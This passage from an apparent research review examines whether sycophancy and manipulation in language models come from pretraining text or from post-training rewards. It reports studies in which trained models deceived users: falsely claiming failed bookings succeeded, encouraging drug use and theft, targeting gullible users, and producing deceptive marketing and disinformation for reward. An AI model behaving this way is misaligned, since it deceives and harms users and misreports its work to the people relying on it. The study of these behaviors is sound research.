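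SycEval has a similar problem. Every SFT checkpoint had a lower overall score than its base model, but the decrease came from mathematics. On medical questions, the score rose from 66.1% to 86.0% in SmolLM3 and from 61.2% to 79.6% in Tülu 3, and rose slightly in OLMo 3, within the margin of error. A model that has become better at arithmetic may be harder to talk out of a correct sum. Yao and colleagues argue more generally that the rate of changed answers depends on both how far a claim moves a model and how firmly the model held its answer, and that post-training changes this firmness far more than it changes the effect of the claim.

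### Other tests of the same checkpoints

Blank and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 7B and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had a user object in one of 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, with little change in the final stage. By this measure, the SFT checkpoint was only 38% as sycophantic as the preference-tuned model.

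The stage that deserves the blame in OLMo 3 thus depends on the test:

| Test of OLMo 3 7B | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | −17.9 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| Perez | +8.0 | +2.2 | +11.7 |
| ELEPHANT | +31.0 | +4.0 | −1.1 |
| Blank and colleagues | not reported | about +20 | about 0 |

SycEval and the test by Blank and colleagues both measure whether a model gives up a correct answer, so it is surprising that their results differ. Differences in design could explain this. The SycEval user proposes a specific wrong answer and often supports it with fabricated evidence, which already succeeded 60.5% of the time after SFT. SycEval also scores each checkpoint on the questions it answered correctly, so the questions vary between checkpoints, while the test by Blank and colleagues uses the same questions throughout.

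Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, went further and held the model's first answer constant. They gave the model a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly already reached, then had the user disagree. A model sometimes abandons such a verdict even without pressure, so they subtracted how often this happened after a neutral remark. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories, including 504 checkpoints saved during pretraining.

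In most of these histories, models yielded to users before any post-training, but the timing varied. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B yielded little until SFT, when the excess rate of abandoned verdicts rose from 10 to 27 points. In OLMo 3 7B, the excess jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a phase between pretraining and SFT in which the developers mixed instruction data into the corpus. This jump came before the checkpoint that OLMo's developers call the base model. A base model's sycophancy may therefore come from training on many examples of an assistant obeying a user, rather than from ordinary web text.

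The typical change between the base and final checkpoints was 11 points, up in some models and down in others. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that preference tuning rarely creates the behavior. But Huang and Cai also found that post-training largely determined which stories made a model yield. They tried to predict this pattern in the final model from earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how each model answered without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using the DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. For the standard version of OLMo 3 7B, using the SFT checkpoint removed 53% and using the DPO checkpoint removed 92%.

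A training stage can therefore change the situations in which the model gives in while leaving the average almost unchanged. Sycophancy benchmarks similarly did not detect the harm in Williams and colleagues' therapy chats.

### Deception in base and instruct models

The studies so far measured sycophancy. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measured deception in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They compared only two checkpoints of each model, the base version and the "instruct" version that Meta released for use as an assistant.

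One model played a speaker with private information and another played a trusting listener. In the housing task, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a small house in a noisy neighborhood, with a garage and a basement but no backyard. In the other tasks, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players bargain over books, hats and balls. The results below are for speakers that were not prompted to deceive.

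The measure, belief misalignment, is the change in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big).$$

Here $\phi$ lists the true facts, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and $n$ is the number of messages from the speaker. A language model estimates the beliefs from the dialogue. Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1 and found a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deception, higher than for the four alternatives they tried.

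| Task | 8B base | 8B instruct | 70B base | 70B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In the housing task, the instruct versions scored 32% and 235% higher than their base models. In the nutrition and charity tasks, they scored lower, by as much as 70% and 24%. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret this as post-training reducing deception in cooperative tasks and often increasing it in strategic ones. This would fit the objective hypothesis, since a model that had learned to pursue success would deceive where deception helps.

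The table supports this only in part. Bargaining is also a strategic task, but there the smaller model's score fell by half and the larger one's stayed the same, so the evidence for an increase comes from one task. The charity worker also has something to hide, since only 65% of donations go directly to helping children, yet misalignment fell in that task. The 235% figure is less certain than it looks, because the base score is low and the larger instruct model's housing score is 0.67 in the paper's table but 0.52 in its text. With 0.52, the increase would be 160%.

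A base model's low deception score may also reflect a lack of ability. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the larger base model may have deceived little because it could not fully engage with the strategy involved in selling a house. If so, post-training may have taught it to play the seller, including the deception that the role involves. Comparing the base and instruct versions can't distinguish this from a learned tendency to deceive. It also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning, because both stages occur between the two versions.

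### Why a stage is not a cause

A change in score over a training stage is the combined effect of everything the developer did during that stage, including the prompt format and the amount of training as well as the text and the objective.

Blank and colleagues separated some of these by rerunning OLMo 3's preference stage from the SFT checkpoint. When they trained on the preferred responses with the ordinary SFT objective, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as with DPO. The full effect therefore needed the contrast with rejected responses as well as the preferred text. In another run, they used only the pairs of large-model and small-model responses and swapped the labels, so that DPO favored the small model's responses. Sycophancy then fell to 0.6%, compared with 35% under the original labels.

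They also reran the preference stage of Tülu 3. In their test, the official DPO checkpoint was slightly less sycophantic than the SFT checkpoint. When they kept the prompts and the DPO objective but replaced the responses, again preferring a large model's answers to a small model's, sycophancy more than doubled. Preference tuning can therefore raise or lower sycophancy in the same starting model, depending on which models wrote the responses. The same complication applies to SFT, because preference-tuned models wrote much of the SFT data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

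The amount of training differs greatly between stages. Counting repeated passes, SmolLM3 was trained on about 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference tuning, OLMo 3 on about 17 times as many and Tülu 3 on about 7 times as many. On the Perez test, SFT raised Tülu 3's score by 12.7 points and DPO by 7.2, but DPO's increase per example was almost four times as large. The increase per example isn't a fair measure of a stage's strength either, because the first examples in a stage may matter more than later ones. A developer therefore can't infer much from a stage's total effect about what would happen if the stage were longer or shorter.

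Prompt format mostly affects the first comparison. Yang and colleagues gave the base models plain question-and-answer prompts instead of the chat format that later checkpoints use. On ELEPHANT, only 15% to 48% of the base models' responses were coherent and relevant. OLMo 3's base model scores 52.9% if only those responses are counted and 36.9% if all are, so SFT adds either 31 or 47 points. In another test, where the models judged whether a poster was at fault, OLMo 3's base model absolved the poster in 99.7% of cases and SmolLM3's in 0.2%, because each gave almost the same answer whatever the post said. Such problems are one reason studies of base models disagree.

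The stage that appears responsible also depends on which checkpoints a researcher compares. SmolLM3 was mid-trained on reasoning text between its base and SFT checkpoints. Its SycEval score fell from 65.9% to 24.5% in mid-training, then rose to 53.4% in SFT. If one leaves out the mid-training checkpoint, SFT appears to have reduced sycophancy by 12.5 points, when it actually increased sycophancy by 28.9 points. On the Perez test, mid-training raised the score from 71.4% to 96.1% and SFT then lowered it to 91.8%, so the increase that the main table seems to attribute to SFT happened in mid-training.

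SmolLM3's developers made the final model without further training, by averaging the parameters of the preference-tuned checkpoint with those of another checkpoint specialized in long texts. These two checkpoints scored 48.0% and 50.6% on SycEval, but the averaged model scored 42.6%. Averaging involves no reward or new text, so neither explains the decrease.

The stages always come in the same order, so the comparison measures what preference tuning adds to a model that has already been through SFT. A small gain in a late stage may mean that the reward was weak, or that earlier training had left little room for the score to rise. For example, SmolLM3 scored 91.8% on the Perez test before preference tuning. A reward that multiplied the odds of agreement by 9 would have raised that score by only 7.2 points, but it would have raised the base model's score of 71.4% by 24.3 points.

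Changing the order would help, but developers rarely release such models. The closest case in Huang and Cai's collection is a set of five OLMo 3 7B models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. For these models, using the base model's pattern of yielding to predict the final model's pattern removed 33% to 94% of the remaining error. For models that had been through SFT, it removed at most 15% on similar measures. Much of the base model's pattern therefore seems to survive when developers skip the intermediate stages. But these five models skipped both SFT and DPO, so they don't show what the same preference tuning would have done without SFT before it.

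## Why do studies disagree about base models?

If the content hypothesis is right, base models should show manipulative behavior, but tests of this, mostly for sycophancy, have given conflicting results. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2023) repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy at any size. Changing the words just before the answer moved one model's agreement rate only from 53.7% to 56.7%, where 50% is neutral, so prompt wording did not explain the difference between the two studies. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but tests of newer ones have not resolved the disagreement.

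In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the base and instruct versions of five models the same multiple-choice questions, with and without a misleading cue such as "I think the answer is X". They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer with it. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times and the instruct version about 5,950 times. In three other families, the base model switched at most 3.9% as often as the instruct version. Qwen2.5 was the exception, with 5,580 switches in the base model and about 3,680 in the instruct version. Yao and colleagues report that Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when a user merely objected.

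### Gap, push and flip

Yao and colleagues argue that part of this disagreement comes from counting changed answers. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. A lineage is a base model and the models trained from it. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base, so there were four base models.

The questions came from four multiple-choice sets. Each question appeared once on its own and then repeatedly with one added sentence that named an option. The sentences varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it. Every prompt ended with "Answer:", and the researchers read off the probability of each option's letter as the next token. From these probabilities they calculated two quantities:

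$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p(\text{model's own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}.$$

The gap before the suggestion measures how strongly the model favored its original answer, and the push measures how far the suggestion shifted the model toward the suggested answer. The model flips when the suggested answer becomes the most probable one, which requires a push at least as large as that gap.

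Suppose two models answer a question with two options, and a user's wrong suggestion gives both a push of 2.

| | Hesitant model | Firm model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer before | 70% | 98% |
| Gap before | 0.85 | 3.89 |
| Push | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gap after | −1.15 | 1.89 |
| Probability of the correct answer after | 24% | 87% |
| Flips? | Yes | No |

The suggestion multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 7.4 in both models, but only the first would qualify as sycophantic in a study that counts changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on the model's starting point, and the same dependence makes a reward's effect hard to read from percentages.

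The difference matters because post-training makes models much firmer. It multiplied the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second by about 2 to 20, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose by at most a few points. Scale had much less effect on the lead. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model had a typical lead of 3.5, compared with 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter instruct model. A firm model's wrong answers are also harder to correct, so a low flip rate isn't necessarily good.

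### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues distinguish two behaviors, of which only deference to a claim in the prompt is already present in every base model. They compared pairs of sentences, such as a claim from a professor and one from a stranger who is almost always wrong, to see which swayed the model more. Base models and the released models trained from them agreed on which sentence had the larger effect in 196 of 200 comparisons.

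Much of this push comes from merely mentioning an option rather than from deference in the ordinary sense. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, produced between half and all of the push that the professor's claim did. In the base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion added only about one unit to the effect of a mere mention, and the unreliable stranger added almost nothing. Post-training raised the added effect of the professor and the user to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama lineage.

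Some of this behavior in base models is also reasonable, because a professor's claim is evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) interprets factual sycophancy as an excess of it, in which models give too much weight to information in their context, including what the user says. In its experiments, deference to users and deference to other sources rose and fell together across models and interventions. If this interpretation is right, pretraining teaches models to use what they read, which is a weaker claim than saying they learn sycophancy by imitating flatterers.

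The second behavior is abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it. After each correct answer, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues sorted the questions into fifths by the size of the gap to compare models at equal firmness. On MMLU, base models abandoned at most 20% of their answers in nearly every fifth, and almost none of their firmest. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Even checkpoints trained with SFT but no preference tuning showed the behavior.

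These results cover only three base models, because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Some pressure in conversation also affected base models. When the user's reply named a wrong option, the Llama base model switched to it on about half the questions, regardless of how confident it had been in its original answer.

Yao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed largely because some measured deference and others measured giving in to objections. This probably explains part of the disagreement, but not the dispute between Perez and nostalgebraist, who both put the user's opinion in the prompt. It also doesn't fully explain the results of Gupta and colleagues. They too put their cues in the prompt and counted flips, in four of the same model families, but most of their base models flipped far less often than those of Yao and colleagues, who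 found that base models flipped more often than the firmer models trained from them.

Differences in accuracy don't explain much of the disagreement. Among questions that OLMo 2 answered correctly without the cue, Gupta and colleagues found a flip rate of 5.3% in the base model and 57.7% after SFT. How the prompt ends may matter more. Yao and colleagues ended theirs with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token. Gupta and colleagues instructed the model to reply with a single letter and compared the letters' probabilities, but a base model may not follow that instruction. Neither study tested this explanation.

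Huang and Cai seem to contradict the second finding, since most of their models gave in to bare objections before post-training. But their moral stories allow only two verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", so objecting to one implies the other. Yao and colleagues' base models also gave in more on the only question set with two options. A base model may also be less likely to stick to a verdict that the researchers wrote for it.

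### What carries over from pretraining

A base model may yield as often as the models trained from it, but on different questions. Huang and Cai used base models to predict which stories would make the final models yield, but this removed only about 3% of the remaining error in the typical lineage.

Two models trained from the same base can respond very differently when a user disagrees with them. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. In Hermes 3, which another developer trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base, a user's disagreement raised the probability that the model would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%. In Meta's own instruct model, the probability rose from 49% to 60%.

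Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked inside the network for evidence that sycophancy is inherited from the base model. They studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran each question with and without a stated wrong answer, then copied one head's output from the run without the wrong answer into the run with it. If this restored the correct answer, the head had helped to carry the wrong answer's influence.

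In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, some attention heads in earlier layers carried the stated opinion, and others in later layers retrieved the answer. The base model shared seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads. The late heads had almost the same average effect in the two versions (0.117 and 0.118, where 1 means that copying a head's output fully restores the answer). The strongest early heads in the instruct model averaged 0.116, but the same heads averaged only 0.051 in the base model.

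Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies an existing mechanism, which fits the finding that deference to claims begins in pretraining. However, each score is a share of that model's own shift toward the wrong answer, so a doubled score doesn't mean the claim moved the instruct model twice as far. The comparison also covers only one pair of models. It uses only questions where both models followed the claim, so it cannot show how often the base model does so.

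Bare objections such as "Are you sure?" seem to use a partly separate mechanism from stated opinions. In the instruct model, only four of the ten strongest early heads for "Are you sure?" were also among the ten strongest for a stated opinion. Several of the others encoded the original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. When the objection included a specific alternative, eight of the ten overlapped with those for a stated opinion. This supports treating responses to bare objections and to stated opinions as separate behaviors, although Chen and colleagues didn't look for the objection heads in the base model.

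"Post-training" includes SFT, so these results don't show that reward does the amplifying. A trait found in a base model also may not come from human writing. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier instruct models to filter its pretraining data and generate some of it. This may be why its base model follows cues so readily, though they could not test the idea. If so, a behavior that seems to come from pretraining may have come from another model's preference tuning.

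### Getting a usable answer from a base model

A chat template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Researchers must either put a base model in this unfamiliar format or prompt it differently from the models trained from it. Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint with and without the template and concluded that it neither creates nor removes deference. However, the template changed the push in base models by up to 1.3 units, a considerable amount when only one or two units separate the strongest claim from the weakest. It also substantially changed the ranking of the claims in Qwen2.5's base model.

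The format can also determine whether a change appears. Huang and Cai saw OLMo 3 7B's jump in yielding during mid-training when they used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. With the chat template, the earlier checkpoints failed a check of whether they understood the task, so there was no valid baseline. Early checkpoints also change their answers without pressure. At the end of its first pretraining phase, OLMo 3 7B abandoned 46% of its supposed verdicts after a neutral remark.

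Sycophancy is even harder to measure in free-form answers, because base models often continue a question-and-answer prompt by inventing another question. Yang and colleagues removed such outputs before scoring. This filtering is sensible, but it means they measured the rate of sycophancy only among continuations that resemble an assistant's reply, which may be a small and unrepresentative part of what the model writes.

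Yang and colleagues also used other language models to judge the remaining replies, and acknowledge that these judges may make errors. Yao and colleagues avoided the need for judges by using multiple-choice questions. When they let the models write freely, the answer letter the models wrote matched the one with the highest probability at least 98.5% of the time for almost every checkpoint.

To measure manipulation, a judge has to decide whether a passage is an attempt to influence the user, because there is no answer letter to check as there is in a multiple-choice test. A base model may instead have written the user's next message, or a story in which one character deceives another. Researchers can also write an honest and a manipulative reply in advance and compare the probabilities that each checkpoint assigns to them. This works for base models, but the comparison also reflects the replies'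 length and style, and it doesn't measure manipulation that the researcher didn't think of.

### Does a base model have a manipulation rate?

When a base model completes a text, it has to predict who is speaking as well as what they will say. For a prompt $x$ that leaves the speaker $s$ open, the probability of a manipulative continuation is an average over possible speakers:

$$p(\text{manipulation} \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\, p(\text{manipulation} \mid x, s).$$

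Suppose a base model would write manipulative advice 1% of the time when writing as an honest adviser and 40% of the time when writing as a swindler. If the prompt makes the swindler 5% likely, the overall rate is about 3%. If changing a few words makes the two equally likely, the rate rises to 20.5%. This increase is about as large as the difference between the two corpora in the earlier worked example, but here the model and its training data are the same.

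Some evidence suggests that base models are sensitive to prompt format. In plain text, the user's opinion moved the OLMo 2 base model more than a professor's did, but less after Yao and colleagues added "User" and "Assistant" labels. Chen and colleagues avoided the phrase "I believe" when testing their base model because plain text has no fixed convention that "I" is the user and "you" is the model.

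A base model's manipulation rate is well defined for an exact prompt, but the model has no single overall rate until someone specifies which speakers and situations to average over. Assistants also behave differently in different roles, but post-training gives them a default speaker. If manipulation increases between the base and SFT checkpoints, SFT may have made the same speaker more manipulative, or it may have selected a more manipulative speaker from those the base model could already imitate. Explicitly giving both checkpoints the same role, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with the role of a house seller, helps distinguish these two explanations.

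The problem is less serious when estimating what a reward adds, because reward training usually starts from an SFT model, which already has a default speaker. If developers apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, the training prompts set the speaker, so the relevant base rate is the one measured with those prompts.

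## What happens when the reward changes and the starting model stays the same?

Comparing successive checkpoints shows the combined effect of everything a developer changed during a stage. A more controlled experiment trains several copies of one model on the same prompts, each with a different reward, and compares their behavior. All the copies learned from the same pretraining text and example responses, so differences in that material can't explain why one copy manipulates more than another.

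The design also takes the base rate out of the comparison. Suppose reward A multiplies the odds of manipulation by $M_A$ and reward B multiplies them by $M_B$. Whatever the starting model's rate, the final rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ satisfy

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} - \ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B} = \ln M_A - \ln M_B.$$

If reward A multiplies the odds of a manipulative response by 9 and reward B halves them, a model that starts at 2% ends at 15.5% under A and 1.0% under B. A model that starts at 20% ends at 69.2% under A and 11.1% under B. For both models, the final odds are 18 times as high under A as under B. As in the earlier worked example, this assumes that all manipulative responses to a prompt earn the same reward.

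Because the corpus is held fixed, the experiment can show that a reward increases manipulation in a model trained on many examples of it, but not what the same reward would do to a model trained on few or none. Each copy also learns from its own responses, so the copies' training text starts to differ as soon as their behavior does.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

In an early demonstration in 2024, Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and placed it in four kinds of conversation.

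| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user tempted by a harmful habit wants support for it | Encourage the habit, including drug use and theft |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | An undecided user asks whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
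| Political questions | The user's question reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Training repeated the following steps:

1. The researchers sampled opening situations from a collection of about 128,000, which another model had written.
2. The model in training replied, and in two of the environments the conversation continued for another turn.
3. A language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
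4. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest.
5. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, a relative of DPO that uses individual responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. The updated model then produced the next round of conversations.

The harmful behaviors appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This is surprising because the starting model behaved almost entirely well except in some of the action-advice conversations, and KTO can only reinforce responses that the model produces. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO was good at learning how small differences between harmless replies affected the rating. If so, the model could reach the harmful behavior gradually, as each round favored slightly more encouraging replies than the last.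 The starting rate of fully harmful replies would then be a poor guide to how easily a reward can produce them.

The result did not depend on KTO or on one model. In preliminary experiments, the researchers instead used ordinary SFT on the best-rated conversations and got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Harmful behavior also increased in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

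### What the simulated users isolate

Comparing the model before and after training doesn't separate the effect of the reward from side effects of training itself. The experiments with mixed populations allow a better comparison, because some therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement and others didn't. The trained model treated the two groups differently, whereas a general side effect of training should have changed its behavior toward both.

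The content hypothesis could still explain which users the model chose. The exploitable users' profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the therapist, and the model might have been imitating the many stories in human writing about people who take advantage of the gullible.

Williams and colleagues tested several other ways of distinguishing the users, in populations where half were exploitable. In one version, the only difference was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to manipulate the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to exploit gullible ones. The researchers think the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. A model wouldn't learn to single out people who like red from stories about swindlers, so it must have learned whom to target from the feedback. This is good evidence for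 the objective hypothesis, although it doesn't show where the model learned how to manipulate.

In another version, both groups of users opened with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% with the others.

Changing which responses could earn approval also changed how the model manipulated users. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini inspect the training conversations and remove those it considered harmful. In the booking environment, the trained model then stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this, even though it could see that the booking had failed and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

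In the therapy and political environments, the filter did remove most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained. It had to generalize from these cases to worse behavior, and its earlier training presumably affected how it did so.

These experiments show that a reward can be enough to make a model trained on ordinary data manipulative. They don't show that the data was irrelevant, because every starting model had been trained on text about manipulation. They also can't establish how often real feedback would have this effect, because the researchers chose situations where manipulation would be rewarded. The researchers acknowledge that some of these situations were unrealistic. In the action-advice environment, for instance, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation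 accordingly.

### Rewards for sales, votes and persuasion

Other researchers have rewarded success with an audience more directly. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. They report that gains in success came with larger increases in harmful content:

| Setting | Gain in success | Accompanying increases |
|---|---|---|
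| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

The increases occurred even when the prompt told the models to stay truthful, so a lack of such instructions doesn't explain them. The 188.6% is a relative increase, which can be large because the original rate was low. The figures show only that success and deception rose together. Attributing the deception to the reward for sales would require comparing the model with another that had the same amount of training on a reward unrelated to sales.

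*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) comes closer to separating the effect of examples from that of reward. The researchers first trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o, covering 707 political issues, to predict how much each turn would change a person's belief. They then tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters in a small crossed design with four conditions: no persuasion training, persuasion-specific SFT alone, the reward model choosing among the model's sampled replies alone, and both together.

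The study found that such training can substantially increase persuasiveness, but this is not the same as increasing manipulation, since good arguments also change people's beliefs. To use the design to separate the effects of data and reward on manipulation, researchers would have to measure how the replies persuaded people in each of the four conditions.

The paper also suggests that heavily post-trained models may give more consistent replies, which leaves less variation for the reward model to act on. This fits the covariance theorem, under which a reward can change a behavior only if that behavior varies among the starting model's responses.

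### Would a meaningless reward have the same effect?

Researchers can check for side effects of training by assigning rewards by coin toss. Every response then has the same expected score, so the idealized formula predicts no change in behavior. If behavior changes anyway, the cause can't be what the reward favors.

The random-reward control became prominent because of a surprising result in mathematics. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues (2025) were the first to show that some models improve substantially even when the reward is random or favors wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Without the random-reward control, a researcher would have credited all 29.1 points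 to rewarding correct answers.

Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer test, AIME 2025. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations:

- **Clipping.** Training algorithms often limit how far one update can change a probability. With random rewards, the upward and downward changes should cancel on average, but the limit can prevent this and strengthen what the model already tends to do. For Qwen, this was solving problems by writing code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.
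- **Memorization.** Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength.** Some researchers calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and they also found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

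The first two explanations attribute the improvement to something the model acquired before training with the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports this general idea by applying random and correct rewards to checkpoints from different stages of a model's training. Early checkpoints barely improved with either reward, while later ones improved with correct rewards but only weakly with random ones. Some runs from mid-training checkpoints reached high accuracy with random rewards.

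These results concern mathematics, but the same problem could arise with manipulation. If a model already has a strong tendency to flatter, a meaningless reward might bring out that tendency. The increase in flattery would then look like an effect of the reward, even though it came mostly from the data. For example, if rewarding approval raised manipulation by 30 points and random thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings raised it by 20, only about 10 points would come from rewarding approval specifically.

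Some results are more vulnerable to this problem than others. A reward assigned by coin toss contains no information about who likes red, so it could not have taught Williams and colleagues' model to single out those users. The same argument does not rule out a random reward as the cause of an overall increase in deceptive marketing, so the random control is more valuable for studies like El and Zou's.

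### Rewarding honesty

Abdulhai and colleagues ran the opposite test, rewarding Llama 3.1 8B for not deceiving people in the house-selling task. They used belief misalignment, their measure of how far the seller misled the buyer. They trained copies of the model to succeed at the task, to keep misalignment low, or to do both.

| Training | Task success | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 |
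| KTO, rewarding success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarding low misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, rewarding both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, rewarding low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, rewarding low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| SFT | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| SFT on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |

The three KTO rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the reward. Misalignment was 0.16 lower when the reward penalized it than when the reward favored success alone. Deception therefore depends on the reward, at least in this task.

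The experiment is a poor test of whether pursuing success causes deception. Rewarding success should have made the seller more successful, but its score fell from 0.52 to 0.40, about the same as in the other KTO runs. Since the training did not make the seller more successful, the nearly unchanged misalignment is weak evidence of what a more successful seller would do.

The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the choice of reward. With the same reward for low misalignment, KTO reached 0.28, while REINFORCE and PPO, reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust the model using the scores of its own responses, reached 0.20 and 0.11. Researchers who changed the reward and the algorithm together could easily mistake one effect for the other. SFT on filtered dialogues did slightly better than KTO without lowering task success, so selecting the training text can achieve some of what a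 reward does.

The PPO result is a 74% reduction relative to the starting model, or 70% using the lower starting score that appears elsewhere in the paper. Abdulhai and colleagues report 77.6%, but that is relative to Meta's instruct model, which wasn't the model they trained. They also tested their trained model on the same measure they had rewarded. Because a language model estimates the buyer's beliefs, some of the improvement may come from the model adapting to that estimator. Human ratings of the new dialogues would help to check this.

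### Which way do existing reward models push?

The experiments above used rewards that researchers had designed. Shapira and colleagues instead tested three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons. They kept the preference data and reward models fixed and changed the prompts. They took factual questions and added either a user's guess, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the model's first answer.

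For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. The responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. Responses that corrected the user scored higher on most prompts, so a reward learned from human judgments can encourage sycophancy on some questions and discourage it on others.

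The researchers then used the scores to predict behavior. They applied best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of several responses, to a different model that had been through SFT. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Best-of-N never changes the model's parameters, so new training text can't explain these changes. Choosing high-scoring responses will almost inevitably produce more of whatever scores well, so the more informative result is that scores for one model's responses predicted the direction of change in another model.

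Shapira and colleagues also found that the same SFT model became more sycophantic after further training with PPO. This fits their account, but the comparison is between two training stages rather than two rewards, so it has the same weaknesses as other checkpoint comparisons.

The measured tilt may partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more confident responses, which a reward model may score higher whether or not they agree with the user. The researchers acknowledge this but did not control for length or strength of sentiment.

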